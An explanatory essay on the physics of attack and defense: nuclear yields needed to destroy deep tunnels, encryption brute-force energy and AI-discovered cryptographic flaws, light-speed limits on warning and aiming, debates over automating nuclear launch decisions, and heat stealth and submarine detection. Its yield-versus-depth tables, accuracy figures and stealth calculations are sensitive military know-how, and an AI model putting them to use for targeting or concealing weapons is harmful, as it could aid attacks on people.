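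The evidence on what tunnels can withstand comes from only eight underground nuclear tests. In the two US tests devoted to structures in granite, Hard Hat (1962) and Pile Driver (1966), every structure in an excavation at least 5 meters wide collapsed. Across all eight tests, most tunnels suffered severe damage at pressures of 1 to 1.5 kilobars or less (a kilobar is about 1,000 times normal air pressure). Some extremely strong tunnels in granite survived 3 to 4 kilobars.

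Strengthening a tunnel adds only limited protection against a nuclear weapon. The National Research Council calculated that a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 3 meters below the surface would severely damage targets up to 501 meters deep if they could withstand 0.25 kilobars. If the targets were four times as strong, the weapon would still do so down to 389 meters.

At these depths, an attack has a substantial chance of failing. For a high probability of destruction, the study's limit is about 200 meters with 300 kilotons and about 300 meters with 1 megaton (1,000 kilotons). Destroying a tunnel 1.5 times as deep therefore takes about 3.3 times the yield, close to the 3.4 times that the cube rule predicts. The first two rows below give the study's limits, and the others apply the rule to greater depths.

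| Depth of tunnel | Yield needed |
|---|---|
| 200 meters | 0.3 megatons |
| 300 meters | 1 megaton |
| 700 meters | 13 megatons |
| 1,000 meters | 38 megatons |
| 2,000 meters | 300 megatons |

The largest weapon that anyone has tested, a Soviet bomb of 1961, released about 50 megatons.

Digging to 1,000 meters takes far less energy than the 38 megatons an attacker needs to reach that depth. A vertical shaft 5 meters wide and 1,000 meters deep contains about 53,000 tons of granite. Lifting that rock to the surface takes at least the energy of 60 tons of TNT. Even if breaking it up takes ten times as much energy as lifting it, the total is less than 0.7 kilotons, and the attacker's figure is more than 50,000 times larger. Rooms at the bottom would add to the defender's total, but even with a million cubic meters of them, the attacker would still use about a thousand times as much energy.

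For this target, protecting takes far less energy than destroying, but the attacker may still need fewer resources. About half a ton of deuterium and tritium would release 38 megatons if it fused completely. A real weapon would weigh much more than its fuel, but probably much less than 53,000 tons of rock. Which side needs fewer resources depends on how hard it is to make fuel, build and deliver bombs, and dig tunnels, which the energy comparison doesn't include.

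The attacker could also aim several weapons at the same spot to dig down toward the tunnel. The National Research Council noted that an attack might disable an underground facility without destroying it. Blocking the entrances and cutting the power and communications would often be enough if the attacker only wants to stop the facility from working. Defenders can respond with extra exits and an underground power plant, but rock typically gets about 25 °C hotter with each kilometer of depth, which makes it harder to keep people and machines cool.

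### Using information to save energy

The same study shows how much energy an attacker can save by placing a weapon well. A bomb that explodes a few meters underground transfers much more of its energy to the rock than one that explodes on the surface, so it can destroy the same deep target with a fifteenth to a twenty-fifth of the yield.

Accuracy matters even more. An attacker that wants a 95 percent chance of destroying a very strong bunker on the surface needs about 70 kilotons if half of its weapons land within 100 meters of the aim point, but less than 1 kiloton if half land within 10 meters.

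Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of future technologies, described a more general trade-off in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which an attacker needs more energy the less it knows about its target. An attacker who knows exactly where you are and what you believe could send a letter that persuades you to change sides. One who knows a little less could fire a laser at your heart. One who knows less still would have to fire a machine gun in your general direction, and one who knows very little would have to blow up the whole area.

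Suppose the attacker in the village example knows only that each village lies somewhere in its own 20-by-20-kilometer square. A 1-kiloton weapon destroys about 0.8 square kilometers, so covering each square would take at least 509 weapons, and covering the whole region would take about 51,000. An attacker with a map needs only 100. Halving the area that might contain a village halves the number of weapons needed. Nine halvings reduce 509 weapons to one, so the map provides about 9 bits of information per village.

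How much energy an attacker can save with a given amount of information depends on the weapon and the target. The attacker also has to obtain that information. The National Research Council assumed in its calculations that the attacker knew each target's location, size and internal layout, which it described as unlikely for the vast majority of targets. Adversaries hide their facilities and use decoys extensively. Information about a moving target's location may also be out of date by the time a weapon arrives.

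Defenders can also use information to reduce the energy they need. A defender who knows the path of an incoming projectile early enough can push it slightly aside, which takes far less energy than absorbing the impact.

Sandberg concludes that computer viruses and very persuasive ideas might be more dangerous in future wars than large explosions. If so, the energy argument is partly about the wrong weapons. The energy an attack needs depends on what the attacker has learned about the target.

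### Encryption and the energy needed to guess a key

Protecting a message with encryption takes almost no energy, but attacking it by trial and error takes an enormous amount. A cipher scrambles the message using a secret key. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 ones and zeros, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but hardly changes the work of using the cipher.

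Physics gives a rough minimum for the energy needed to try them all. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space today, this comes to 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. A computer that erases just one bit for each key would therefore need:

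1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.6 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules

A phone can encrypt a message with a negligible fraction of its battery. Trying every possible key to decrypt that message would take as much energy as about 25 billion Suns emit in 10 billion years, at roughly 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules each.

Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. A reversible computer, which can run every step backward, erases almost nothing and could in principle use much less energy. The figure of 25 billion stars is therefore a minimum only for ordinary computing, and a mature civilization might need fewer.

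Quantum computers can also reduce the work. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, finds one item among N in about √N steps, so finding a 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, steps. If each step still erased one bit at the same temperature, the minimum energy would fall to about 9 × 10¹⁵ joules, roughly the yield of a 2-megaton bomb.

A real quantum computer would need much more than this, because each step involves many operations and the machine has to keep correcting its errors. The steps also have to run one after another. At a million billion steps per second, a single machine would take about 10¹⁶ years, and splitting the search among 100 machines would make it only ten times faster. The defender can also switch to a 512-bit key, which brings the number of quantum steps back up to 2²⁵⁶.

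### Shortcuts that avoid trying every key

All these figures apply to brute-force attacks, which try keys until one works. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but people can break it with a pencil by counting how often each symbol appears. An attacker who has found a flaw may therefore need far less energy than it would take to try every key.

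AI systems found several flaws of this kind in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a message. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), the AI model Claude Mythos Preview worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that experts had missed in two years of review. For the smallest test version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

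SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reported that the attack on this version took about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) pointed out that the attack was still impractical against the larger HAWK-512. But it reduced HAWK-512's security from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, making it at least a million times easier to break than its designers intended. According to Birch, the designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew HAWK from the US government's process for choosing new standards.

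The results against AES, the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share a key, were much more limited. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Claude made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still requires the target to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. Aumasson saw no threat to the full cipher and thought the failure to find a stronger attack might be the more significant result. One model's failure is some evidence that AES is strong, but it can't prove that no shortcut exists.

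In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic designs. Eight designs failed to meet their stated claims, and three others withstood the agents' attacks. One of the eight was a commitment scheme, which should work like a sealed envelope, but the sender could change the message to any other after sealing it. In all eight, the underlying mathematical problem remained hard, and the mistake was in what the designers had built on top of it.

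Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic AI Discovers New Theoretical Method to Break Encryption* (2026) reported another result on December 1, about lattice cryptography, the family of methods that includes HAWK. Attackers can't currently use the result in practice.

These discoveries changed how many computations an attacker needs, which is a matter of mathematics, but not how much energy each computation takes. Two mature powers would both know of such shortcuts, and the defender would stop using any cipher that had one. If ciphers without shortcuts exist, keeping a secret would take far fewer resources than breaking the cipher by brute force.

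At least one encryption method is secure however much mathematics the attacker knows. In the one-time pad, the sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. Claude Shannon proved that an attacker can then learn nothing from the scrambled message about the original except its maximum length. Every possible message of that length has a key that would produce the same scrambled text, so an attacker who tried all the keys could not tell which message was the real one. But both sides need to share as much secret key in advance as they will ever send in messages.

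Cryptography would matter most against seizure. If machines run a settlement's factories and weapons, an attacker who can forge commands to them might take over everything intact, using almost no energy. Good cryptography can prevent this unless the attacker steals the keys or finds a mistake in the software. It helps much less against denial, because an attacker can jam the settlement's radio links without knowing any key.

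## How the speed of light limits warning and aim

Information cannot travel faster than light, so each side in a war fought across long distances sees the other as it was some time ago. This delay helps the attacker because the defender learns of an attack only after it has begun, but it also helps the defender because the attacker may aim at a place the target has already left. Which effect matters more depends on the distance and on how well the target can move.

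### Warning time

Suppose an attacker at distance D launches a projectile at speed v while the defender is watching. Light from the launch, traveling at speed c, reaches the defender after a time D/c. The projectile arrives after D/v. The defender's warning time is the difference:

warning time = D × (1/v − 1/c)

A laser beam travels at the speed of light, so it gives no warning at any distance. Sensors near the launch site can make a warning more reliable but not earlier, because their signals travel no faster than the beam.

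An intercontinental missile that covers 10,000 kilometers at 7 kilometers per second takes about 24 minutes. Light covers the same distance in 0.03 seconds, so the defender could have almost the whole flight as warning. A projectile launched from ten light-years away at more than half the speed of light takes much longer to arrive, but most of that time passes before the defender can detect the launch.

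| Speed of projectile | Warning from ten light-years | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 406 days | 28 megatons of TNT |
| 0.99c | 37 days | 131 megatons |
| 0.999c | 3.7 days | 459 megatons |

A projectile at 0.999c needs 3.5 times the energy of one at 0.99c and gives the defender a tenth of the warning. Its kinetic energy per kilogram is (γ − 1)c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), so at very high speeds the energy is roughly proportional to γ. The warning time over a distance D is approximately D/(2cγ²), so it falls roughly as the inverse square of the energy. If the attacker doubles the energy per kilogram, the defender has about a quarter of the time and would have to be four times as far away to get it back. The projectile also delivers the extra energy to the target.

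*Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) argues that the radiation and matter in space impose a speed limit somewhat below the speed of light, so a target's warning time can't shrink indefinitely.

The table also assumes that the projectile reaches full speed at once. If it accelerated at the strength of Earth's gravity for the whole ten light-years, it would arrive about 340 days after the light from its launch, however much energy it used. To keep the delay from acceleration down to one day, it would have to accelerate at about 350 times Earth's gravity. A long acceleration helps only a defender whose sensors can detect it.

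*Colder Wars*, an online essay about interstellar war, concludes that preemptive strikes are almost guaranteed because attacks come without warning. In its worst case, an enemy throws a moon at nearly the speed of light, and the alert arrives only shortly before the moon. This would be a strong reason to strike first if the victim had to respond before the impact, but it is a weaker one if the victim can move out of the way or has forces elsewhere that can retaliate later.

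### Aim lag

The attacker's information is out of date as well. A shooter at distance D sees the target where it was D/c ago, and a beam takes another D/c to get there. The aim lag is therefore 2D/c. If the target accelerates at a rate a during this time, it ends up off its predicted path by:

½ × a × (2D/c)²

A target accelerating at 1 meter per second squared, about a tenth of Earth's gravity, can move 2 meters from its predicted position if the shooter is one light-second away, and about 7 kilometers if the shooter is one light-minute away. Steady motion doesn't help the target, because the shooter can predict it. A planet moves at many kilometers per second, but its orbit is so regular that it is effectively a fixed target.

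A target of radius R can escape a narrow beam aimed at its center if it moves by more than R during the aim lag. Setting the formula equal to R gives the distance at which this becomes possible:

D = c × √(R/2a)

The targets below are invented, and a beam that has spread out on the way would push the distances up.

| Target | Radius | Acceleration | Distance beyond which it can dodge |
|---|---|---|---|
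| Small spacecraft | 10 meters | 10 m/s² | 0.7 light-seconds (210,000 km) |
| Large ship | 100 meters | 1 m/s² | 7 light-seconds (2.1 million km) |
| Habitat | 5 kilometers | 0.01 m/s² | 500 light-seconds (150 million km) |

The last distance is about that from Earth to the Sun. Within these distances, a beam gives no warning and the target can't dodge it, so light speed favors the attacker. Farther out, light speed favors the defender as long as the target keeps changing course. If the target can't move, light speed favors the attacker at any distance.

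The fuel needed for dodging falls steeply with distance. If the shooter is one light-minute away, the large ship has two minutes to get 100 meters off its predicted path, which takes a push of a little under 1 meter per second. Since a shot could arrive without warning, the ship has to repeat this every two minutes. Over a year the pushes add up to about 220 kilometers per second, far more than any chemical rocket can manage. At one light-hour the ship has two hours for each move, and the yearly total drops to roughly 60 meters per second, similar to what a geostationary satellite uses to hold its position.

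Aim lag also affects a defender trying to shoot down a weapon, but it makes almost no difference near Earth. An acceleration of 10 meters per second squared moves a missile only 0.2 millimeters off its predicted course during the lag of a laser 1,000 kilometers away.

### Projectiles that can steer

Unlike a beam, a projectile can carry sensors and an engine to correct its aim as it gets closer. A faster projectile gives the target less warning, but it is also harder to steer.

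A target ten light-years away could start to accelerate sideways as soon as it detects the launch of a projectile traveling at 0.999c. By then the projectile is 3.7 light-days away. Light from the target's maneuver reaches the projectile about halfway through that remaining distance, so the projectile has only half as much time to correct its course as the target has to move aside. Because the sideways distance covered grows with the square of the time, the projectile needs four times the target's sideways acceleration to hit it.

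Relativity also makes steering harder. At this speed, the sideways acceleration that the defender observes is only 1/γ², or about 1/500, of the acceleration on board the projectile, so the engine has to produce about 2,000 times the target's acceleration. For a projectile at speed v, this ratio is (c + v)/(c − v), which is only 19 at 0.9c. An attacker therefore has to choose between a fast projectile that gives little warning and a slower one that steers well, unless it has enough projectiles to cover every place the target could have reached.

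### From detection to decision on Earth

Distances on Earth are too short for light speed to matter much. Light following the surface would take at most 67 milliseconds to travel between any two points on Earth, and a signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a geostationary satellite and come back. Missiles take minutes to arrive, and most of the delay in responding to them comes from equipment, procedures and people.

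Gravity also limits how fast an attack can arrive. A missile that coasts for most of its flight can't cover 10,000 kilometers in much less than 21 minutes, the time an object in the lowest possible orbit would take. If it went faster, it would climb and overshoot. A mature attacker could shorten this time by using engines to push the missile toward Earth throughout the flight, or by launching from closer. An orbital-speed missile launched from 1,000 kilometers away would need only about two minutes.

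Cortino and Murphy (2026) write in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that U.S. satellites would detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars would then track the missile. Hays (2026) estimates in *On the Precipice* that an intercontinental attack would give as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and an attack by submarine or hypersonic missile only a few minutes.

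Several steps have to fit into this time. As Hays explains, the military first checks the warning against independent sensors, such as satellites and radars, because one kind of sensor might be wrong. Officials then hold conferences to assess the threat, brief the president and discuss the options. A president who decides to retaliate has to confirm their identity with a code and choose a plan. The military then sends an encrypted order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

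The crews have to decode the order, check that it is genuine and unlock the weapons within a set time. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined the rules that US Strategic Command uses to test these steps. The command estimates how reliably crews complete the steps, but it leaves this estimate out of its calculation of the chance that a warhead will reach its target. Hayes argues that this omission may make commanders overconfident in their ability to retaliate.

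Most of the steps take about as long for a fast missile as for a slow one, so any time lost to a faster missile comes out of the president's time to decide. If a missile arrives in 30 minutes and everything except the decision takes 18, the president has 12 minutes. If it arrives in 20 minutes, the president has 2. This may be one reason estimates of the decision time differ so much. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts it at potentially less than 20 minutes, while 112.ua's *When It Comes to Nukes and AI*, summarizing a Vox article, puts it at 2 or 3.

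A defender can gain time by noticing preparations before a launch. An article in The New Republic describes US interest in using AI to do this, an approach called "left of launch". The speed of light doesn't limit how early a defender can predict an attack. But a prediction of an attack that nobody has ordered yet can be wrong, and it also gives the defender a reason to strike first.

### Launch on warning

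The time pressure is greatest under launch on warning. A country with this policy fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead explodes, so that the attack doesn't destroy the missiles first. If the warning is false, the country starts a nuclear war by mistake, and as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Use Authority* points out, nobody can recall or abort a nuclear missile after launch.

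Even a very good warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a surprise attack happens once every 1,000 years on average, and a convincing false alarm once every ten. Then only about one alarm in 100 is real. If better technology made false alarms 100 times rarer, half of the alarms would still be false.

This problem has nearly caused disaster. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite report of incoming American missiles was an error.

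A country can also wait for the first explosions before it retaliates, or ride out the entire attack. Hays notes that US plans include elements of all three approaches, and that the government deliberately leaves its intentions unclear. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes US policy simply as launch on warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) proposed "decide under attack", which would give the president the option of ordering a delayed response. It was meant to reduce the risk of both reacting to a false alarm and failing to respond to a real attack.

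Warning time matters much less to a country whose weapons can survive an attack, because it can more easily wait before responding. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, observes that a country without vulnerable missile silos would have no need to launch silo-based missiles on warning. Submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days later if the enemy can't find them and orders can still reach them.

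### The case for automating the response

Computers can either help people judge a warning or judge it for them. The argument for helping is fairly strong. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using each object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor. Hays thinks clearer warnings could leave time for longer discussions among more people.

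Replacing people with machines could guarantee retaliation even after an attack has killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it gave launch authority to an official in a protected bunker.

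Perimeter responded only after it detected explosions, so a false radar track alone could not set it off. It also gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch on warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their surviving the first half hour. A fully automatic system could also remove the official, saving the time that person needed to decide, but this is a small benefit if the weapons can survive the attack anyway.

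Automation might also make threats more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war may back down because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but a computer would follow its program. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of Parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia made different kinds of threats to keep NATO from helping.

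All three experiments gave some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or more effective than threats that left the decision to people, though the results were somewhat inconsistent. Automated threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they made the public see it as more dangerous and support higher military spending than vague threats did. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that countries might automate their weapons to coerce others as well as to deter attacks. The experiments measured reactions to a written scenario, so they are limited evidence about how leaders would behave in a real crisis.

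### The case against automating it

A computer that analyzes every sensor can still be wrong if all its data come from the same faulty source. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data in 1979 would almost certainly have treated the training tape as a real attack. A realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce, so detecting the mistake required information from outside the system. Agahi adds that an AI may correctly recognize a missile launch without understanding the political situation that makes an attack likely or unlikely.

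Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't fully solve this. If computers handle everything from the first sensor reading to the recommendation, the president has no independent basis for disagreeing. People also tend to trust computers too much (automation bias). Lin therefore prefers to require "meaningful human control", although the term has no settled definition.

Governments have so far promised to leave the decision to people. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. They also describe nuclear uses of AI as currently a low priority for the Pentagon, though work continues in areas such as cybersecurity. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping it controllable, according to the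 Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

Few people argue for fully automatic launch. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, supports using AI to study how a crisis might escalate, but expects the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions to outweigh the benefits. Putting the promises into practice is harder. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that translate human control into specific safeguards. Compliance would be difficult to verify, since inspectors can count missile silos but, as Lin points out, can't easily tell what a computer is doing.

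### Reaction times at technological maturity

On Earth, people can usually take their time deciding if their weapons are safe. In space, how far away they must be to do this depends on the speed of the attack. Against a projectile at 0.999c, a defender who needs ten minutes to decide must be at least 7 light-days from the launch, about 1,200 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. A machine that decides in a hundredth of a second needs only 10 light-seconds. Mature powers that live close together would therefore have a strong reason to automate their defenses, especially for actions such as dodging, where a false alarm wastes only a little fuel.

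Retaliation doesn't require warning, because it can wait until after the attack. *Colder Wars* suggests hiding a fleet in deep space that listens for a regular signal from home and sets off to retaliate if the signal stops. A faster projectile gives the attacker no advantage over such a fleet. But a broken transmitter could start a war, and the fleet would still have to work out whom to attack. *Colder Wars* points out that an attacker might throw an asteroid stolen from a third power's star system, so that the fleet retaliates against the wrong civilization.

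## Hiding and finding at the limits of sensors

A fleet kept back for retaliation is useful only if the enemy can't destroy it first. *AI and ISR*, an online essay on military surveillance, describes two traditional ways to protect nuclear weapons. A country can harden them by burying missiles under concrete and steel, or conceal them in submarines, forests and mountains. Concealment has always been cheaper, and it makes hardening unnecessary as long as nobody can find the weapons.

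An attacker can usually hit a target it has found, including silos, cities and most habitats. Distant ships that keep changing course are an exception, because they can move between being observed and the weapon arriving. The balance between attack and defense therefore often depends on whether finding a target takes fewer resources than hiding it.

### How signals weaken with distance

The light reaching a passive sensor, which only collects what the target gives off, weakens with the square of the distance. Radar sends out its own pulse, which weakens with the square of the distance on the way to the target. The echo weakens by the same factor on the way back, so the returning signal falls with the fourth power of distance. Doubling the range therefore takes 4 times the sensitivity for a passive sensor and 16 times the power for a radar.

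Stealth works better against passive sensors than against radar. Reducing a target's heat emissions to a hundredth cuts a passive sensor's detection range to a tenth, while reducing its radar reflection by the same factor cuts the radar's range only to about a third. But radar reveals its user. The pulse travels one way to reach the target but must return to reach the radar, so the target can usually detect the radar from farther away than the radar can detect the target.

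### Noise and false alarms

Some signal arrives at any distance, but the searcher has to distinguish it from noise, the random signals from the background and the sensor itself. If a sensor receives an average of 10,000 background photons a second, the actual count typically varies by about 100, the square root of 10,000. Observing for 100 times as long collects 100 times the signal but only 10 times the noise. A passive sensor has to observe for 16 times as long to double its range if nothing else changes.

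A wider telescope helps more because it collects more light from the target and takes in background from a smaller patch of sky. Doubling its width can double its range, and each such doubling quadruples the mirror's area.

The searcher also has to choose how strong a signal must be to count as a detection. Suppose a sensor makes a million separate tests an hour, and a real target produces a signal averaging four times the typical noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the choice of threshold has these effects:

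| Threshold (multiples of typical noise) | False alarms per hour | Chance of detecting the target in one test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 84% |
| 4 | 32 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 16% |

Better software can improve these odds by making fuller use of the data, but only up to a point. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that programs for tracking moving targets can fail even with unlimited computing power if false alarms are too dense. The program can no longer determine which detections belong to the same object, and it starts tracking objects that don't exist. Once two powers both have the best possible software, noise limits how well they can track targets.

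### Waste heat in space

Almost all the energy that a machine or a living thing uses ends up as heat. Air and water carry this heat away on Earth, but a spacecraft has to radiate it or throw away warm material. A surface of area *A* at temperature *T* radiates a power of:

*P* = *εσAT*⁴

Here *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power, and *ε* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the surface radiates. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, a perfect radiator gives off about 460 watts per square meter. Empty space is far colder, so a warm object stands out against it.

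A spherical ship with a radius of 13 meters and a surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 1 megawatt. A searcher 150 million kilometers away, the distance from Earth to the Sun, could look for it with a 10-meter telescope cold enough that its own heat does not obscure the ship. In the infrared band where the ship is brightest, the telescope would receive roughly 5,000 photons a second from the ship and perhaps 15,000 more from warm Solar System dust in the same direction. The total over one second would vary randomly by about 140, so the ship's signal would be about 35 times the noise.

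A searcher who doesn't know where to look could scan the whole sky in less than three hours. This telescope can distinguish about 10 trillion separate spots, and a camera with a billion pixels would cover them in 10,000 one-second exposures. With so many spots, a detection threshold of five times the noise would produce about 3 million false alarms, so the searcher should raise it to eight times the noise, which the ship's signal would still easily exceed.

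At 100 times the distance, the telescope receives one photon from the ship every two seconds, against the same 15,000 a second from the dust. Each exposure would have to last about 44 days, and the whole search would take 1,200 years. A thousand telescopes could do it in a little over a year if the ship stayed still. But a ship moving sideways at 30 kilometers per second would cross one of the telescope's spots in about eight minutes. The searcher would have to combine short exposures along every path the ship might have taken, and the many extra tests would create more chances of a false alarm.

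### What a hider can do with its heat

Using less power is the simplest way to hide. A ship that runs on 10 kilowatts instead of 1 megawatt is detectable at about a tenth of the distance. It could also spread the same heat over a larger, cooler surface. At 150 kelvin it would need 16 times the area it needs at 300 kelvin, but it would radiate at longer wavelengths, where a telescope of a given size produces a blurrier image.

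A ship can also cool the side that faces the enemy. At 30 kelvin, each square meter radiates a ten-thousandth as much as at 300 kelvin. Keeping that side at 30 kelvin takes a refrigerator, which needs at least 9 joules of work to move 1 joule of heat to a radiator at 300 kelvin on the far side. The radiator must then emit all 10 joules, so cooling the front makes the ship brighter from behind.

The hider can narrow the beam of heat further, but only by enlarging the opening that emits it. Confining the heat to 1 percent of the sky at the same temperature requires an opening with about 25 times the area of an ordinary flat radiator. A narrow beam works well against one observer in a known position. But if the enemy has scattered 500 small sensors in random directions, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one is in the beam, though that sensor must also be close enough to detect the heat.

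A ship can instead store its heat for a short time. Melting ice absorbs 334 kilojoules per kilogram, so a ship using 1 megawatt could hide for a day by melting about 260 tons of ice. It would later have to release that heat or dump the water.

None of these methods does much to hide a ship that is using its engines. A 1,000-ton ship that accelerates at 0.1 meters per second squared, with exhaust leaving at 10 kilometers per second, puts 500 megawatts into the exhaust. If 1 percent of this escaped as visible heat, it would be five times the heat from the rest of the ship. A fleet braking from interstellar speed would be much brighter.

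### The glow of a relativistic craft

A surprise attack might use a projectile that coasts with its engines off to make it harder to detect. Yurtsever and Wilkinson investigated whether the projectile's speed alone would make it visible. Space is full of faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe, about 412 photons per cubic centimeter. A fast-moving projectile hits these photons head-on and reflects them forward with much more energy, as a moving bat speeds up a ball.

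At 0.99c, a craft's flat front surface multiplies the energy of a photon it reflects straight ahead by about 200. The reflected cosmic microwave background, which has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, then looks like the glow of an object at more than 500 kelvin, bright in the infrared. Yurtsever and Wilkinson calculated that an observer somewhat to one side of the craft's path would see the apparent temperature drop quickly while the brightness rises. They know of no natural source that changes in this way, and the effect doesn't depend on the craft's type of engine.

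The pattern is distinctive, but it's probably very faint. Their formula for drag implies that a craft with a frontal area of 100 square meters, traveling at 0.99c, would put only about a quarter of a watt into the reflected light. Even with this light concentrated forward, a 10-meter telescope ten light-years away would receive less than one photon a year. If the craft were as far away as the Sun, the telescope might receive a few dozen photons a second, but the craft would arrive only five seconds after its light.

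The pattern is much less obvious at a speed of 0.64c. A designer could also reduce the signal toward a particular observer by tilting the front surface by 10 degrees, which can direct the most energetic reflections away from that observer.

Interstellar gas would probably make the craft much brighter. If the gas has a density of one hydrogen atom per cubic centimeter, the same craft at 0.99c would hit particles carrying about 190 megawatts, as measured on board. Some would pass through a thin craft without giving up all their energy, and a needle-shaped craft would hit fewer of them. But whatever energy the craft absorbs becomes heat, so it can't stay completely cold even with its engines off.

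### Why the sea hides submarines

Submarines are the best place on Earth to hide nuclear weapons, because seawater absorbs most of the signals that sensors use. Salt makes the water conduct electricity, so a radio wave loses energy by creating electric currents in it. At 10 kilohertz, a very low radio frequency, a wave loses 63 percent of its strength in about 2.5 meters. At 100 megahertz it loses as much in 2.5 centimeters, so radar can't reach a submerged submarine.

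Blue-green light travels farther. Lidar, which measures the reflections of laser pulses, can reach about 200 meters down, according to *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* (Lisman, 2019), and some people expect this to increase to 500. Extending the range is difficult because absorption reduces light exponentially with distance. If a beam falls to 37 percent of its strength every 25 meters, looking 100 meters deeper adds 200 meters to the round trip and cuts the returning light by a factor of about 3,000.

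Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts to scan for submarines. The laser would have to send about 2,000 pulses a second, because the satellite moves at 7 kilometers per second and several pulses must hit each target. Clouds would block the laser much of the time, and any object about 10 meters across could cause a false alarm.

Sound travels well in water, so navies mostly search for submarines by listening. A Chinese study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away US equipment could detect submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer-wide passage near Okinawa. An array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometers and a fast one at up to 49. A large array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometers and a fast one at up to 90.

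Detection ranges vary so much partly because conditions in the sea vary. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Variations in the water also distort sound before it reaches the sensors, which limits how much bigger arrays and longer listening can help. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shrinking the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it modeled.

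Searchers can use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound, but submarines can hear it from much farther away than it can find them. Other methods have short ranges or work only in good conditions:

- **Magnetic sensors** detect the distortion that a steel hull causes in Earth's magnetic field, at about 1 kilometer. Some people claim that quantum sensors could reach 6 kilometers. The signal falls with the cube of distance, so this would take 216 times the sensitivity, and a sensor that sensitive would be easy to fool with decoys.
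- **Radar satellites** can sometimes detect the effect of a submarine's wake on the sea surface. The chance drops sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong, and Stefanick found no evidence that satellites can reliably track missile submarines on patrol.

### How long a search takes

Stefanick analyzed a hypothetical search in which ten US attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Each missile submarine patrols its own area of 600,000 square kilometers. The US knows the boundaries of these areas and sends two attack submarines to each. The attack submarines move at 10 kilometers per hour and detect everything within 10 kilometers, with no false alarms.

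Each attack submarine covers 200 square kilometers an hour, so a pair can cover its area in 63 days. But if the missile submarine is moving, it may drift into water the pair has already searched. The chance of finding it after *t* days is then about 1 − e^(−*t*/63), which reaches 95 percent only after roughly 180 days. The chance that the attackers have found all five missile submarines is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after roughly 180.

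These assumptions strongly favor the attacker, which faces no decoys, mines or defenders. US missile submarines also have patrol areas about ten times as large, so finding them would take roughly ten times as long.

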